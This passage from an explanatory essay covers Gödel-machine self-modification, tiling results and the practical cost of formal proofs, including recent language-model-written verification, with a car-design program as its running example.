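The last condition is strong. Suppose the best car next month will be worth 8. The program must expect at least 8 from its later choice before it knows which car that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. If the program expected only 7 and already knew of a car worth 7.5, it would rather commit to that car now. Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the condition and finds that errors carry over without growing. If the program's estimate is too low by at most 0.1, no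 self-modification can look more than 0.1 better than acting normally. The program may still modify itself for an apparent gain within that limit.

Demski and colleagues describe their theorems as sketches. The theorems give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change itself, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove that a particular change would be an improvement. They also exclude modifications that add computing speed or better methods of reasoning, which are the main reasons for self-improvement.

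### What a proof costs

Even where a proof exists, the machine has to find it. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked towards an implementation in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) and *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012). They built a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, that could run a Gödel machine's self-referential code, and they compared ways of organising its proof search. This groundwork did not produce a machine that proved and carried out a useful rewrite of itself. Even self-inspection is awkward because, as Schmidhuber had noted, a program can't reliably read a value such as its own instruction pointer, which changes while the program reads it.

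Proving even ordinary software correct took years of expert work. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

Language models have since made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

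The closest work to a machine that checks rewrites is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). With the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and cover 239 test programs (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026), an average of about 750,000 lines per program.

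Nobody needs to read every line of such a proof. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that a language model can safely write nonsense in a proof, because a small, separately verified checker rejects anything invalid and the model tries again. Fallenstein and Soares's agent divides the work the same way, between a clever suggester and a simple verifier.

The difficulty of finding proofs is therefore a weaker objection to the Gödel machine than it was in 2012, at least for rewrites whose benefits depend only on code. Making proofs easier to find doesn't get around Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove, however long the proof. Claude's proofs don't run into this limit because the libraries don't act on proofs, and the people who rely on the checker trust it from outside. The car program could perhaps prove that a faster checker accepts exactly the same proofs as its present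 one, since this is a property of code, but it still couldn't prove that everything the two checkers accept is true.

### From correct code to higher reward

Each of Claude's 239 results is a statement that a test program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The facts needed to prove this are in the code and in a model of the processor and operating system. Because the proof covers every permitted input, it doesn't depend on how likely each one is.

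Suppose the car program wants to replace its routine for estimating fuel use with a faster one. "The new routine gives the same answer for every design, in fewer steps" is a similar kind of statement, and the program may have enough computing resources to prove it. To prove the target theorem, the program must also show that the time saved will gain more reward than the switch loses, and that it wouldn't do better to wait for another rewrite.

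The code is much less help if the proposed change is to start designing electric cars. As in the earlier lever example, the program can prove that the change is worthwhile only if its axioms put a high enough lower limit on the probability of success, which here is the probability that an electric car will sell. To choose such an axiom, the program needs evidence about buyers, which might come from a few trial sales but can't come from a better prover.

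Even proofs about code depend on assumptions about the world outside it, and a proof about car buyers would have to assume far more. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports on 105 million test runs of a program verified in the proof language Lean. The runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, but found two bugs in places the proofs didn't cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs rely on.

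Validating a requirement is also difficult because "3 litres is the right limit" isn't a mathematical statement until someone defines "right". If it means that cars within the limit earn more, the program again needs axioms about buyers. If it means that the limit expresses what the designers wanted, the axioms would have to state what they wanted, which is what the requirement was already trying to do.

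Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the specification and the model. They also observe that writing a specification formally exposes assumptions people had left unstated. A prover that is easy to run could help the car program's designers find such assumptions. If it proved that a car with no seats would satisfy every requirement on their list, they would know the list was incomplete, though they would still have to decide what to add.
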